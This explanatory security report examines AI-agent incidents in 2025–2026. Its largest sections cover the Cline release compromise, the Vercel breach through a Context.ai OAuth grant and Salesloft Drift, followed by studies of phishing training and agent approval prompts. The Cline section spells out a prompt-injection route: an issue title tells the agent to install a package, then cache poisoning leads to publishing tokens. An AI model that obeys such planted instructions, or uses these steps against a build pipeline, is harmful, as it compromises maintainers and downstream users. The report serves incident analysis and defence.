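
In December 2026, AWS previewed identities for individual agents. Security and governance were a key focus of the agent strategy it presented that month at its annual re:Invent conference, according to *Trust and security top of mind as AWS CEO Matt Garman outlines* (Kelly, 2026).

An agent's identity shows which agent is making a request, and its permissions determine what it may do. If the shop's ten agents share one role, a log entry may show that the role read the staff records but not which agent was using it. The security team might then have to cut off all ten agents to stop one. With separate identities, the team could trace the request to the public agent, cancel that agent's access and leave the other nine running. It could also write a rule that only the staff records agent may open those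 records, and raise an alarm when any other agent tries.

Customers could already get some of this by writing a separate role for each agent. A built-in identity would save them from doing so by hand, which matters most for companies that never change the defaults. But an identity doesn't restrict an agent's access by itself, so ten agents with ten identities and the old wildcards would be as exposed as the ten agents with wildcard roles in the table, although an investigator could work out more quickly what had happened.

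It is not yet clear whether each new agent will start with access only to its own resources, or whether AWS will move existing agents to the new system. It is also unclear whether a stolen identity would work from an attacker's own computer, as the credentials in AgentCorruption did. If AWS tied each identity to the virtual machine in which its agent runs, an attacker would have to keep working through the agent, where filters and logs might catch the attack.

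## How a GitHub issue led to a compromised Cline release

Cline is an open-source AI coding tool that programmers install as a code editor add-on or a command-line program. Its developers work in public on GitHub, a site for storing and collaborating on code. Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue, a public post that reports a bug or requests a feature. In December 2025, Cline set up an AI agent to answer new issues. On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen credential to publish an altered version of the command-line program, which installed other software without asking the user.

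Eight days earlier, the security researcher Adnan Khan had described in *Clinejection* (2026) a route from the agent to that credential. Cline acknowledged the flaw in its *Post-mortem*. EchoLeak and AgentCorruption were research demonstrations, but the unauthorised Cline release reached users.

### How a build pipeline works

Large software projects automate much of their routine work, and on GitHub they can do this with a service called GitHub Actions. A project's maintainers, the people who control its code, write files called workflows. Each workflow lists steps to run when something happens, such as somebody opening an issue, or at a set time each night. GitHub runs the steps on a machine that it discards afterwards. The workflows that test, build and publish a program make up its build pipeline.

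Cline had a workflow that published a nightly version, an early build for people willing to test the latest changes. Building a program usually means downloading many packages of other people's code. To save time, a workflow can store those packages in a cache for later runs to reuse. All the workflows that ran on Cline's main branch, the official copy of its code, shared one cache. Any of them could read from it and add to it, even if the file defining that workflow contained nothing about caching.

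A workflow publishes the result by sending it to a registry, from which users download it. Cline distributed its command-line program through npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, and its editor add-on through the VS Code and Open VSX marketplaces. The workflow authenticated with a token, a long string that serves as a password. Anyone who copies such a token can publish from their own computer until the project cancels it.

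### From an issue title to the publishing tokens

The agent that answered issues ran on Claude Code Action, Anthropic's component for using Claude in a workflow. Cline let any GitHub user trigger the agent and gave it tools for running commands, writing files and fetching web pages. The workflow inserted each issue's title into the model's prompt alongside Cline's instructions, so a stranger could add instructions to the prompt by opening an issue with them in the title.

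Khan tested this on a copy of Cline's repository. Khan wrote an issue title saying that the agent had to install a helper package before it could continue, and linked to a package under Khan's control. Claude Opus 4.5 installed it in every attempt. Installing a package can automatically run a script inside it, so the model had no chance to inspect the code first.

An attacker who did this to Cline would have controlled a temporary machine that could edit issues and read code that was already public. The only valuable secret on it was Cline's key for Anthropic's models. The workflow's permissions were narrow, unlike those of the default roles on AgentCore, but the attacker could have used the shared cache to get around them. Someone who reviewed the workflow in isolation might still have considered it low-risk.

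A workflow cannot overwrite an existing cache entry, but GitHub deletes the least recently used entries once a cache exceeds 10 GB. An attacker could therefore fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the genuine packages, then save altered ones under the same names. This was much harder when GitHub deleted entries only once every 24 hours. On 20 November 2025, a month before Cline added its agent, GitHub began deleting them immediately, so an attacker could finish within minutes.

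The next nightly release would have loaded the altered packages and run the attacker's code on a machine that held the publishing tokens for npm and both marketplaces.

The nightly tokens could also publish Cline's production versions, the ones most people use. The marketplaces tie a token to a publisher, not to a single add-on, and Cline published both versions of its add-on under one identity. npm can limit a token to one package, but Cline used the same package for both. Cline's production workflow did not load the cache, and Cline told Khan that a maintainer had to approve its releases, but a thief with a nightly token could bypass both precautions and publish directly to ordinary users.

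### Khan's reports and Cline's response

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the agent |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw through GitHub's private channel and by email |
| 8 January | Khan emails a Cline developer |
| 18 January | Khan messages Cline's chief executive |
| 7 February | Khan emails again and receives only a ticket number |
| 9 February | Khan publishes; Cline removes the agent within 30 minutes and starts replacing credentials |
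| 10 February | Khan forwards an anonymous claim that stolen npm and Open VSX tokens still work |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked every publishing token |
| 17 February, 11:26 UTC | Someone publishes the altered version, 2.3.0 |
| 17 February, 19:23 UTC | Cline publishes a clean version, 2.4.0, and soon afterwards marks 2.3.0 as one not to use |

The flaw was open for 50 days, 39 of them after Khan first reported it. Cline removed the agent within half an hour of Khan's post, so the repair was easy. The failure was in vulnerability intake, an organisation's routine for receiving reports of flaws, judging their urgency and assigning someone to act. Cline had a private reporting channel and a security email address but did not act on the reports it received there. It later told Khan that its response time had been "unacceptable".

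Cline also made a mistake when rotating its credentials, which means replacing old ones with new ones. It replaced the marketplace tokens but deleted the wrong npm token, leaving the exposed one active. Staff saw no active tokens on npm's page for the organisation's tokens, but that page did not show the exposed token. They could have found the mistake by checking whether npm still accepted the exposed token.

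The anonymous message gave Cline a second chance to find it. A company cannot easily tell whether such a claim comes from a real thief or a hoaxer, but testing the token takes little effort. After the release, Cline admitted to Khan that it should have investigated the warning more carefully instead of treating the rotation as complete.

### What the altered version did

Cline compared version 2.3.0 with the previous release and found that the program itself was identical. The only file that had changed contained a new version number and an instruction to install OpenClaw, the personal agent that Zhang and colleagues attacked by email in their memory tests.

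The security company StepSecurity counted about 4,000 downloads, as Likhith (2026) reports in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*. This is close to normal traffic. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* includes an estimate of 90,000 downloads a week, or about

90,000 / 7 × 8 / 24 ≈ 4,290

in eight hours. The number of people affected may be lower, because automated builds also download packages. According to The Hacker News (2026), Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

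Cline's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), rates the severity as low. Plate (2026) agrees in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, because OpenClaw is legitimate software and the altered release did not start its background service. Likhith is more worried because that service can run commands and read a user's files. Plate's argument is more convincing for this release, but the installation still left a powerful agent on machines whose owners had not chosen it.

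Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, objects to the low rating. The disagreement is partly about whether to rate the harm the release did, which was small, or the harm it could have done, since the same token could have delivered a program that stole passwords. The stolen access may also have extended to Cline's editor add-on at first. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) notes that the add-on had more than five million installations, many of which would have updated automatically. Cline's partly successful rotation had disabled the marketplace tokens by 17 February, which removed the attacker's most dangerous option.

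StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared. Cline's automated workflow had published earlier versions with a signed record of their origin, but this one came from a user account without one. The altered version still remained the current one for nearly eight hours. Companies that used Cline could have avoided it by refusing any package less than two days old, a check that StepSecurity sells, but such a rule also delays urgent security fixes unless someone makes exceptions for them.

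### Who took the token, and when

The agent had the flaw Khan described, the npm token was exposed and still active, and someone used it without authorisation on 17 February. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how that person obtained the token.

There is good circumstantial evidence that someone used the agent. Khan found unusual failures in Cline's nightly workflows between 31 January and 3 February. The failures matched the traces left by Cacheract, a tool Khan had published to demonstrate cache attacks. Khan concluded that someone had probably altered the cache, but could not tell whether they had started with the agent.

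Bargury then used an AI agent to search a public archive of GitHub activity. The archive showed that an unknown account had opened an issue with a planted instruction in Cline's real repository on 28 January, 12 days before Khan's post. The account closed the issue about five minutes later and retitled it "user error". The instruction's wording closely resembled Khan's tests, which had been visible in a public copy of the repository since 2 January. Khan confirmed that the copy had been public, denied owning the account, and said that the tests had not touched Cline's own repository.

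Bargury has high confidence that this account's owner stole the token and published the altered version, probably as a demonstration. The evidence for the attempted injection is strong, but the link to the release is weaker because the scripts the account used are gone and no public record connects the account to the npm token. Others may have found the flaw, since the configuration resembled one that the security company Aikido had already described publicly. The harmless payload fits a demonstration, but it does not establish who published it or why.

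The dates make it unlikely that Khan's post caused the theft. Cline removed the agent within half an hour of the post, and the attack also needed a nightly release to run, so anyone who used this route had almost certainly taken the token before the post. If Bargury is right, Khan's public tests revealed the method even though the written report was still private. Researchers can avoid this by testing in a private copy of the repository. Cline could have made the leak harmless by acting on the report in the 27 days before the attacker's issue appeared.

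### Which controls would have stopped the release

The table assumes that the thief used the route Khan described.

| Control | Would it alone have stopped the release on 17 February? | What could still have gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No tools for running commands or writing files | Yes | The agent could post false or misleading replies |
| No shared cache in the release workflows | Yes | An attacker could steal the key for Anthropic's models |
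| A separate package and token for nightly versions | Yes | An attacker could publish a harmful nightly version |
| A monitored security inbox | Yes, if Cline had removed the agent before the theft | An attacker could find the flaw before Khan did |
| Verified revocation on 9 February | Yes | The thief could publish something before that date |

Restricting the agent's tools was probably the easiest of these controls to apply. An agent can label an issue and suggest an answer with the tools Khan recommended, which read files and make a few calls to GitHub. It does not need to run arbitrary commands. Cline agreed, writing that the arrangement was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", which is the ability to run any command on the machine.

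Removing the cache from the release workflows would have made builds somewhat slower, but it would have protected the tokens from any other workflow an attacker took over, with or without an AI agent. Separate tokens would have helped only if the nightly workflow had no access to the production token. Cline would also have needed a second npm package and a second publisher identity on the marketplaces, because another token for the same package or publisher would not have helped.

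Verified revocation is the only control in the table that would have worked regardless of how the thief obtained the token. But on Bargury's timeline, the attack began 12 days before Cline tried to revoke the tokens, and a faster thief could have published to all three registries in that time.

Cline's releases already used a stronger protection called trusted publishing, in which npm accepts a package from a named workflow that proves its identity with a short-lived credential. But according to Plate, Cline had apparently not disabled publishing with older, long-lived tokens, so the thief could still publish with the exposed one. Disabling token publishing would have stopped the release on 17 February even though the exposed token had not been deleted.

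Most of the controls in the table were missing at Cline, so its attacker would have faced far fewer obstacles than EchoLeak's discoverers, who had to defeat several working controls in turn. Any one of the table's first three controls would have blocked the attack route, without a better model or filter.

### What Cline changed

Cline removed its AI issue workflows and says any future ones will be read-only and unable to run commands. It stopped using caches in workflows that handle publishing credentials. It now publishes to npm only through trusted publishing, with no long-lived tokens, and each version carries a signed record of the code and workflow that produced it. When staff replace a credential, they must test that the old one no longer works or match its fingerprint (a short value that identifies it) instead of relying on a dashboard.

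The company also checked every release published between 21 December and 17 February and found no other unauthorised version. When it wrote the post-mortem, it was still arranging outside audits and setting up a formal process for vulnerability reports, with deadlines and active monitoring of its inbox. These unfinished changes matter most for avoiding another 39-day delay, because removing one agent does not help a researcher who reports a different flaw.

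Trusted publishing proves which workflow published a package, but an attacker who can run code inside that workflow may be able to publish a harmful package with a genuine record. Removing the cache is therefore still important. The registry can also have flaws, and *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reported one in October. *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (Ose and Steindler, 2026) describes changes GitHub had announced in July, which were meant to disrupt such attacks and limit their effects.

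### Agents in other build pipelines

Cline's mistake was not unusual. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13,392 workflows that used AI components and confirmed 496 (3.7%) as exploitable. In 86.5% of those, an attacker's text could enter through an issue. Only 21 of the 1,033 components examined explicitly controlled who could trigger them.

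Taking away the agent's tools would not fix most of these workflows, because in 419 of the 496 a later script used the model's output. An attacker could influence that script without the agent running any command. Wang and colleagues recommend checking the output against a fixed list, such as the labels a project allows. They also suggest giving the agent only the issue's number and having it fetch the issue's text with a restricted tool. This keeps the text out of the maintainers' instructions, but the model still reads it and may follow instructions in it.

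Such flaws are difficult to report, even for researchers. Wang and colleagues prioritised 187 previously unknown cases, but 102 of the repositories offered no private way to report them. By publication, they had received 26 responses, and maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 cases.

One of the acknowledged cases was an agent that labelled issues for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In November 2026, *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder) described an attack that began with that workflow and used cache poisoning to work towards a compromised Codex package. The attack also required escaping a sandbox, which Cline's attacker would not have had to do. Attackers can also use issues to steal data. *GitLost* (Levi) describes how a public issue made GitHub's own agent service leak material from an organisation's private repositories.

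Newer models reduce the risk but do not remove it. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in real GitHub workflows. Six of nine models resisted every attack placed in the text of an issue or a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code). But seven of the nine obeyed both attacks placed in a configuration file, which contains standing instructions for coding agents. An outsider can include such a file in a pull request, and the agent's software then loads it as if the project's owner had written it. Each attack ran only five times, so a model that never failed in the tests could still fail up to about 43% of the time.

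The same tests measured how well defences stopped attacks and how much they interfered with ordinary work. With no defence, all nine attacks on agents that reviewed pull requests succeeded. Restricting the agents' tools reduced that to five, and adding two more measures, which kept GitHub's credential off the disk and removed instruction files from the proposed change, reduced it to two. When the workflow also served only people on a trusted list, no attacks succeeded, but the agents completed only three of five ordinary tasks. That last restriction would not have suited Cline, whose agent was there to answer strangers.

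## How one employee's grant to an AI tool exposed Vercel

Vercel hosts other companies' websites and web applications. On 19 April 2026 it disclosed that an attacker had entered its internal systems and obtained passwords and keys that some customers stored there. Its bulletin (Vercel, 2026) traces the attack to Context.ai, a small company whose AI product one Vercel employee was using. Context.ai held a token that let its agents act on the employee's work Google account. The attacker stole the token and used it directly, without needing to plant instructions for a model to follow.

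### What an OAuth grant gives an outside company

An OAuth grant is a user's permission for an outside application to act on their account, held as a token and needing no password. Suppose an employee signs up for an AI tool that drafts presentations and clicks a button to connect it to Google. Google describes a process that runs roughly as follows:

1. The tool sends the employee's browser to a Google page, with a list of the permissions it wants. Each permission, called a scope, covers one kind of access, such as reading Gmail or editing files in Google Drive.
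2. The employee logs in to Google, entering a login code if the company requires one. Google shows the permissions and asks whether to allow them. The tool never receives the password.
3. If the employee agrees, Google sends the tool a code, which the tool's server exchanges for two tokens. The access token opens the account within the approved scopes and usually lasts an hour. The refresh token lets the tool obtain new access tokens.
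4. The tool stores the refresh token and can keep using the account when the employee is away, or has forgotten about the tool.

Google checks the password and login code in the second step, so a thief who copies the tokens afterwards needs neither. The thief usually also needs a secret that identifies the tool to Google to renew access, but an intruder on the tool's servers may well find both the tokens and the secret there.

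A refresh token can last for years if the tool keeps using it. Nango, which sells integration software, warns developers that a token may expire after six months without use. The user or an administrator can also revoke it. According to Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*, changing the password cancels tokens that give access to mail, but a token that covers only files may survive.

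Google advises developers to request each permission only when a feature needs it. An app with a calendar button can ask for calendar access when the user clicks it, but the maker of a general office agent doesn't know what its users will ask for next. Requesting every permission at the start avoids interrupting users later, but it gives the maker broad access that most users rarely need.

### From Context.ai to Vercel's customers

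Context.ai launched its AI Office Suite in June 2025 for people signing up on their own. Its agents built documents, presentations and spreadsheets, and could also act in a user's other applications. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) states that Vercel was not a customer, but at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions.

In March 2026, Context.ai discovered an intruder in its AWS environment. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to investigate, notified one customer it believed was affected, and shut down both the environment and the product. In April, it learned, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably copied some users' OAuth tokens before the shutdown. Shutting down a server does not cancel tokens already copied from it, because Google controls whether they work. Context.ai does not mention revoking the tokens in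 March.

The attacker used one of the tokens to enter Vercel's Google Workspace, the company's mail and file service, and took over the employee's Google account. From there, the attacker reached the employee's Vercel account and then Vercel's internal systems. Neither company has explained exactly how the attacker did this. A token normally allows only the actions in its scopes and does not let its holder log in as the user. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) suggests the attacker may have reached the internal systems with passwords found in mail or files, or through a shared login system.

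Once inside, the attacker looked for customers' environment variables. These are settings that a program reads when it is built or run, and they often include database passwords and keys to outside services. Vercel let developers mark a variable as "sensitive". Vercel's *Sensitive environment variables are now available* explains that the company encrypted all variables but decrypted sensitive ones only while building the customer's program, whereas anyone with the right access could display the others. The attacker listed and decrypted unmarked variables, and Vercel found no evidence that the attacker had read any marked ones. Encryption alone gave little protection because Vercel's systems would decrypt an unmarked value for whoever controlled an authorised account.

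Vercel told a "limited subset" of customers to replace their credentials, and later found that the attacker had compromised a small number of other accounts. It has not published a total. Trend Micro estimates that a typical project has 10 to 30 environment variables, so a company with 50 projects might keep 500 to 1,500 on the platform. Vercel warned customers that deleting a project would not be enough, because a stolen database password works until someone changes it.

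Vercel also maintains Next.js, a widely used toolkit for building websites. An altered release could have done far more damage than the altered version of Cline did. Vercel checked its published packages with GitHub, Microsoft, npm and the security company Socket, and found no tampering.

### What outside researchers added

Neither company has said how the intruder first got into Context.ai. Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* offers a likely explanation. The firm collects data that criminals have stolen with malware, and its records show that a program called Lumma Stealer infected a Context.ai employee's computer in February 2026. The browser history included searches for Roblox game cheats, which often carry such malware. The stolen data included logins for Google Workspace and several developer services.

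The timing of the infection fits, and Hudson Rock had no other infection on record for Context.ai. But Hudson Rock sells this kind of data, and the timing does not prove that the intruder used those logins. Trend Micro lists the infection as confirmed by Context.ai, but Context.ai's statement does not mention malware. Hudson Rock also points out that the infected employee could manage Context.ai's own projects on Vercel. That access would have exposed Context.ai's secrets but, unlike Vercel's account of a stolen grant, does not explain how someone entered Vercel's internal systems.

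The Hacker News (2026) reports that OX Security believes the employee installed Context.ai's browser extension and signed in with their work account. It also reports that Jaime Blasco, Nudge Security's technology chief, found that Google had removed the extension from its store on 27 March, and that the extension contained a separate grant for reading Google Drive files. However, the application that Vercel asked other companies to look for has a different identifier, so the extension may not have been the source of the stolen token.

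One customer said OpenAI warned them on 10 April, nine days before Vercel's disclosure, about a leaked key. The customer said the key existed only on Vercel. Trend Micro treats this as a single unconfirmed report, and the report does not show that Vercel knew of the breach by then. It is still a good reason to investigate such warnings promptly.

Someone using the name of ShinyHunters, a known criminal group, offered to sell the stolen data for $2 million. Austin Larsen of Google's threat intelligence group thinks the seller was probably an impostor. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, strongly suspected that AI had sped up the attack, according to CyberScoop's *Vercel’s security breach started with malware disguised as Roblox cheats*. Rauch cited the attackers' speed and their knowledge of Vercel, but an ordinary script can also list variables quickly.

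### Why the agent mattered

Blasco concluded that "none of this required a novel AI attack technique". Neither company's account includes a prompt injection. The attacker sent requests to Google with a valid token, so a model more resistant to such attacks, a filter on incoming text or a design such as CaMeL would have made no difference. A conventional program with the same grant would have been just as dangerous.

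The agent product mattered because its maker held access to users' accounts. An agent that works across a person's mail, files and calendar needs permission for all of them, and one that works unattended needs lasting permission. Its maker then stores the tokens that grant this access for every user in one place. Vercel believes the theft may have affected hundreds of Context.ai's users across many organisations. Blasco adds that the companies holding these grants are often young and lack mature security programmes.

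As with the credentials stolen on AgentCore, the thief is limited by the scopes in the grant, not by restrictions on the agent itself. If the office assistant may only draft replies but its token also allows sending mail, the thief can send mail.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts of August 2025

Attackers had used the same weakness on a larger scale eight months earlier. Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft, talks to potential customers. Companies connect it to services such as Salesforce, where they keep customer records. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker used stolen Drift tokens to export data from many companies' Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August.

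Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* reports that the attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025, then entered Drift's AWS environment and took customers' tokens. Salesloft did not explain how the attacker got into the account, according to Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach*. After exporting the data, the attacker searched it for passwords and cloud keys that might open other systems.

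Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations (*Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*). Salesforce referred to a "small number of customers". By September, 22 companies had confirmed that they were affected (The Hacker News, 2025). The true number is probably between 22 and 700, since some victims may not have disclosed the breach and some of the 700 may have lost nothing.

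| | Salesloft Drift | Context.ai and Vercel |
|---|---|---|
| Who connected the product | Companies that used it for their business | An employee of a company that was not a customer |
| Where the attacker found the tokens | Drift's AWS environment | Context.ai's AWS environment |
| What the tokens opened | Salesforce records and a few Google mailboxes | An employee's Google account, which led to Vercel's systems |
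| Who lost data | Potentially more than 700 organisations | Vercel and an undisclosed number of its customers |

The Drift attacker took data from each company directly and used a program to repeat the theft. At Vercel, a longer attack began with one token and reached customers who had no dealings with Context.ai. The response to the Drift attack also differed, in that Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled every Drift token for Salesforce on 20 August, and the attacks on Salesforce data stopped.

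Salesloft initially indicated that the theft affected only customers who had connected Salesforce, but on 28 August Google confirmed that the attacker had also stolen tokens for reading email. Those tokens gave access only to mailboxes that companies had connected to Drift. Elastic, a software company, found one exposed mailbox and no effect on its Salesforce data. Some customers therefore suffered less damage because they had given Drift limited access, even though they could not control Salesloft's security.

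### Dividing the responsibility

Context.ai and Vercel each partly blame the other. Context.ai points to the employee's grant and to Vercel's settings, which appear to have allowed it. Vercel emphasises that the attack originated at Context.ai. Both points are fair, because the compromise at Context.ai and the grant at Vercel were separate failures.

The employee made a mistake by giving a self-serve product full access to a work account. But Google's permission screen lists what an application wants and cannot show how well its maker will guard the tokens. An employee who reads it carefully still lacks the most important information. Large numbers also work against relying on individual care. Suppose a company has 300 employees, each with an independent 0.5% chance in a given year of granting broad access to a tool whose maker then loses the token. The chance of at least one such loss is

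1 − 0.995³⁰⁰ = 0.778, or about 78%.

If everyone became twice as careful, it would still be about 53%. These figures are illustrative. An administrator can protect all 300 people with one setting.

By default, Google Workspace lets staff sign in to any outside application, and that application can request any of the user's Google data, according to Google's guide for administrators. Vercel has not said whether it used this default, but its settings let one employee make a decision that put customers at risk. Because Vercel holds other companies' secrets, it had good reason to require a second person to review such decisions.

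Context.ai was responsible for protecting the tokens and for finding out quickly what the intruder had taken. Its investigation in March missed the token theft. When an intruder has been in a system that stores tokens, it is safest to cancel them all, even without proof of theft. Users then have to reconnect their accounts, but that matters little when the product is closing anyway. Cancelling the tokens might still have come too late for Vercel, since Trend Micro dates the attacker's use of the token to March, and neither Context.ai nor Vercel says when it happened.

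How much customers lost depended on how their secrets were stored. Trend Micro criticises Vercel for leaving the sensitive setting off unless a developer switched it on for each variable. Some customers did, but a developer who forgot saw no warning, and their program still worked. The same problem kept broad roles in place on AgentCore. Vercel was better placed to fix this than the thousands of developers using it, and a safer default would have helped however an intruder got in.

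### What Vercel changed

On 20 April, the day after the disclosure, Vercel announced that new variables would be sensitive by default. It also added an overview of a team's variables and made its activity log easier to search. In July, Vercel began hiding sensitive values of 32 characters or more in build logs (Healey, 2026, *Build logs now redact Sensitive Environment Variable values*).

Vercel's *Environment variables now use Config and Secret types* explains that the company later replaced the sensitive setting with a choice between two types. Team members can read a Config value after saving it, but nobody can view a Secret again. Existing sensitive variables became Secrets automatically. Developers now have to choose a type for each value, though they can still put a password in the wrong one. Vercel also retired a policy that let teams force every new variable to be sensitive, because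 it covered harmless settings too, though some cautious teams may miss it.

A customer's program still needs its secrets to work, so an attacker who can change the program may be able to make it reveal them. The new types mainly stop people from doing what this attacker did, which was to read stored values through Vercel's own tools.

Vercel closed the incident on 16 October 2026, saying it had completed all remediation actions. Its bulletin lists no change to the rules on which outside applications its own staff may connect. Vercel may have tightened those rules privately, but the changes it published address the last step of the attack, not the grant that began it.

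### Bans, approved tools and review

Security teams often call staff use of unapproved AI tools "shadow AI". The term covers both pasting text into a personal chatbot account and connecting a tool to company systems. Pasting a contract exposes only that contract, while granting a tool access to a mailbox can expose years of mail, including messages that arrive after the employee has stopped using the tool.

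Connected tools are also easier to find. Google's administrator console lists the outside applications that have accessed company data, how many users each has and which scopes it requested. An administrator can use this list to count the company's connected AI tools without surveying staff. The list doesn't show text that staff paste into personal accounts. Trend Micro adds that many Google Workspace subscriptions keep records of OAuth activity for only six months, so older misuse may be impossible to trace.

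A company can enforce a ban on connections by blocking every application that an administrator has not reviewed. This would probably have prevented the grant at Vercel. The usual objection is that people with work to finish will find a way around the ban, perhaps by forwarding documents to a personal account that the company can't monitor. This is a real drawback, but an outside tool would then have only the forwarded documents, not ongoing access to the whole mailbox. A ban may therefore reduce the worst losses even if it doesn't reduce AI use much.

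Offering an approved agent gives staff less reason to look for their own. It also lets the company negotiate how the supplier stores tokens and how soon it must report a breach. But approval does not guarantee safety. Companies had chosen Drift for their own business, so a rule against unapproved tools would not have protected them. If everyone uses one approved supplier, a breach there also exposes more accounts at once.

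Administrators can limit a tool's access as well as decide which tools to allow. Google lets them approve an application for specific scopes only. They can also block high-risk scopes, such as reading all mail or all files, while still allowing access to files the user selects. An agent that builds presentations could then open only the Drive documents an employee chooses. This would be less convenient than letting the agent find the documents itself, but someone who stole its token would have access to much less data.

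The review has to be quick, or staff will treat it as a ban. By default, Google lets employees request access to applications for which administrators have not yet chosen an access setting, according to a Google notice that Devicebase reposted. Employees cannot request applications that an administrator has specifically blocked. A sensible arrangement for most companies would let staff sign in to new tools that ask only for their name, email address and profile picture, and require approval for anything more. Reviewers could then spend their time on the few requests that involve mail, files or customer records. They should also set a date to recheck each approval, since a supplier's product and security can change.

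When an administrator restricts a Google service such as Gmail or Drive, Google also cancels tokens already granted to applications that the administrator has not trusted. Those applications stop working immediately, so the administrator can avoid disrupting work by first checking which tools are connected and approving the ones staff depend on.

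## What trials show about staff training and approval prompts

An administrator can block unreviewed applications, but an organisation still relies on its staff to decide what an agent may access, approve its actions and report problems. Companies train staff for this, and many agents use approval prompts, which ask a person to allow an action before the agent takes it. The best evidence on training comes from studies of phishing, in which an attacker uses email to trick the reader into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password.

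### The UC San Diego Health trial

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed an eight-month experiment at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. In 2023, the centre sent each of 19,789 employees one simulated phishing email a month, using ten different messages. An employee failed a test by clicking the link.

The centre randomly assigned employees to five groups of roughly 3,950. Clicking the link opened an error page for the control group and a training page for the other four. Two of those four groups received a page of advice and two an interactive exercise. In each pair, one group's version was generic and the other's pointed out the warning signs in the email the employee had just fallen for.

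Training helped only slightly, with an average failure rate 1.7 percentage points lower in the trained groups than in the control group. The choice of email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients fell for a fake message about an Outlook password, while 30.8% fell for one about vacation policy, and trained staff fell for the vacation email about as often as untrained staff. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once.

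One likely reason for the small effect is that few people read the material. Depending on the group, employees closed the training page immediately in 37% to 51% of sessions. Over half of all sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed the training in only 24% of them. Most staff saw no training in a given month, because only those who clicked received it.

Employees who completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than those who did not. This may be partly because more careful people chose to finish it. But completing a page of static advice brought no such benefit, which suggests that the exercise itself helped. The centre also required a yearly online security course, and employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it long before.

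Other trials are little more encouraging. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain and colleagues showed a training page to half of the employees who clicked on a phishing email. In the trained half, 801 people clicked on two or more phishing emails, compared with 647 in the other half. A smaller trial by Lain's team, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found a small benefit. But as Ho and colleagues point out, emails that only warned staff about the consequences of another failure worked just as well as the training. The benefit may therefore come more from the reminder than from the training content.

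### What carries over to agents

The findings about attention probably also apply to approval prompts. Most of the medical staff treated training as an interruption to their work, and an employee waiting for an agent to finish a task has the same reason to click past a warning.

Skill at spotting suspicious emails is less useful against attacks on agents. A phishing email only works if a person reads it, but staff may never see an instruction planted for an agent, as in the zero-click EchoLeak attack. They may see only the agent's request for approval or its finished work.

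Staff may also be less suspicious of an agent than of a stranger's email, because they gave the agent its task. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this by having 303 people do realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with agents that had been secretly compromised by the research team. Afterwards, the researchers asked them whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

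When the only warning was a notice at the start, 8.6% of people noticed the problem. With a reminder beside every answer, 20% did, and with an alert that interrupted them when the agent's output was suspicious, 25% did. The paper gives two different sets of group sizes, so the differences between the warnings are uncertain, but most people missed the problem with each type of warning.

Before the tasks, about 75% of participants were confident they could spot problems with AI, but the confident ones noticed no more than the others. Some people who saw warnings but noticed nothing wrong came to trust the agent more, because they took the warnings as a sign of a well-protected product.

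### How often people approve requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). By contrast, users rejected 39% of Claude's plans for a whole task, though they may often have done so for reasons unrelated to security.

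Most of a coding agent's commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. To measure how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured, and approving the command did not run it.

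Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline is called approval fatigue. People who have approved many requests stop looking closely at new ones.

Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which an AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. It blocked 937 of them (89%). Of the 116 it missed, the testers had caught only six, so requiring both the model and the person to approve each command would have raised the share stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' misses had been independent of the model's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116, so the commands the model missed were apparently also hard for people to recognise.

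These figures come from a company explaining why it was replacing human approval with its own product. The testers also had none of their own code or data at risk, so they may have been less careful than engineers at work.

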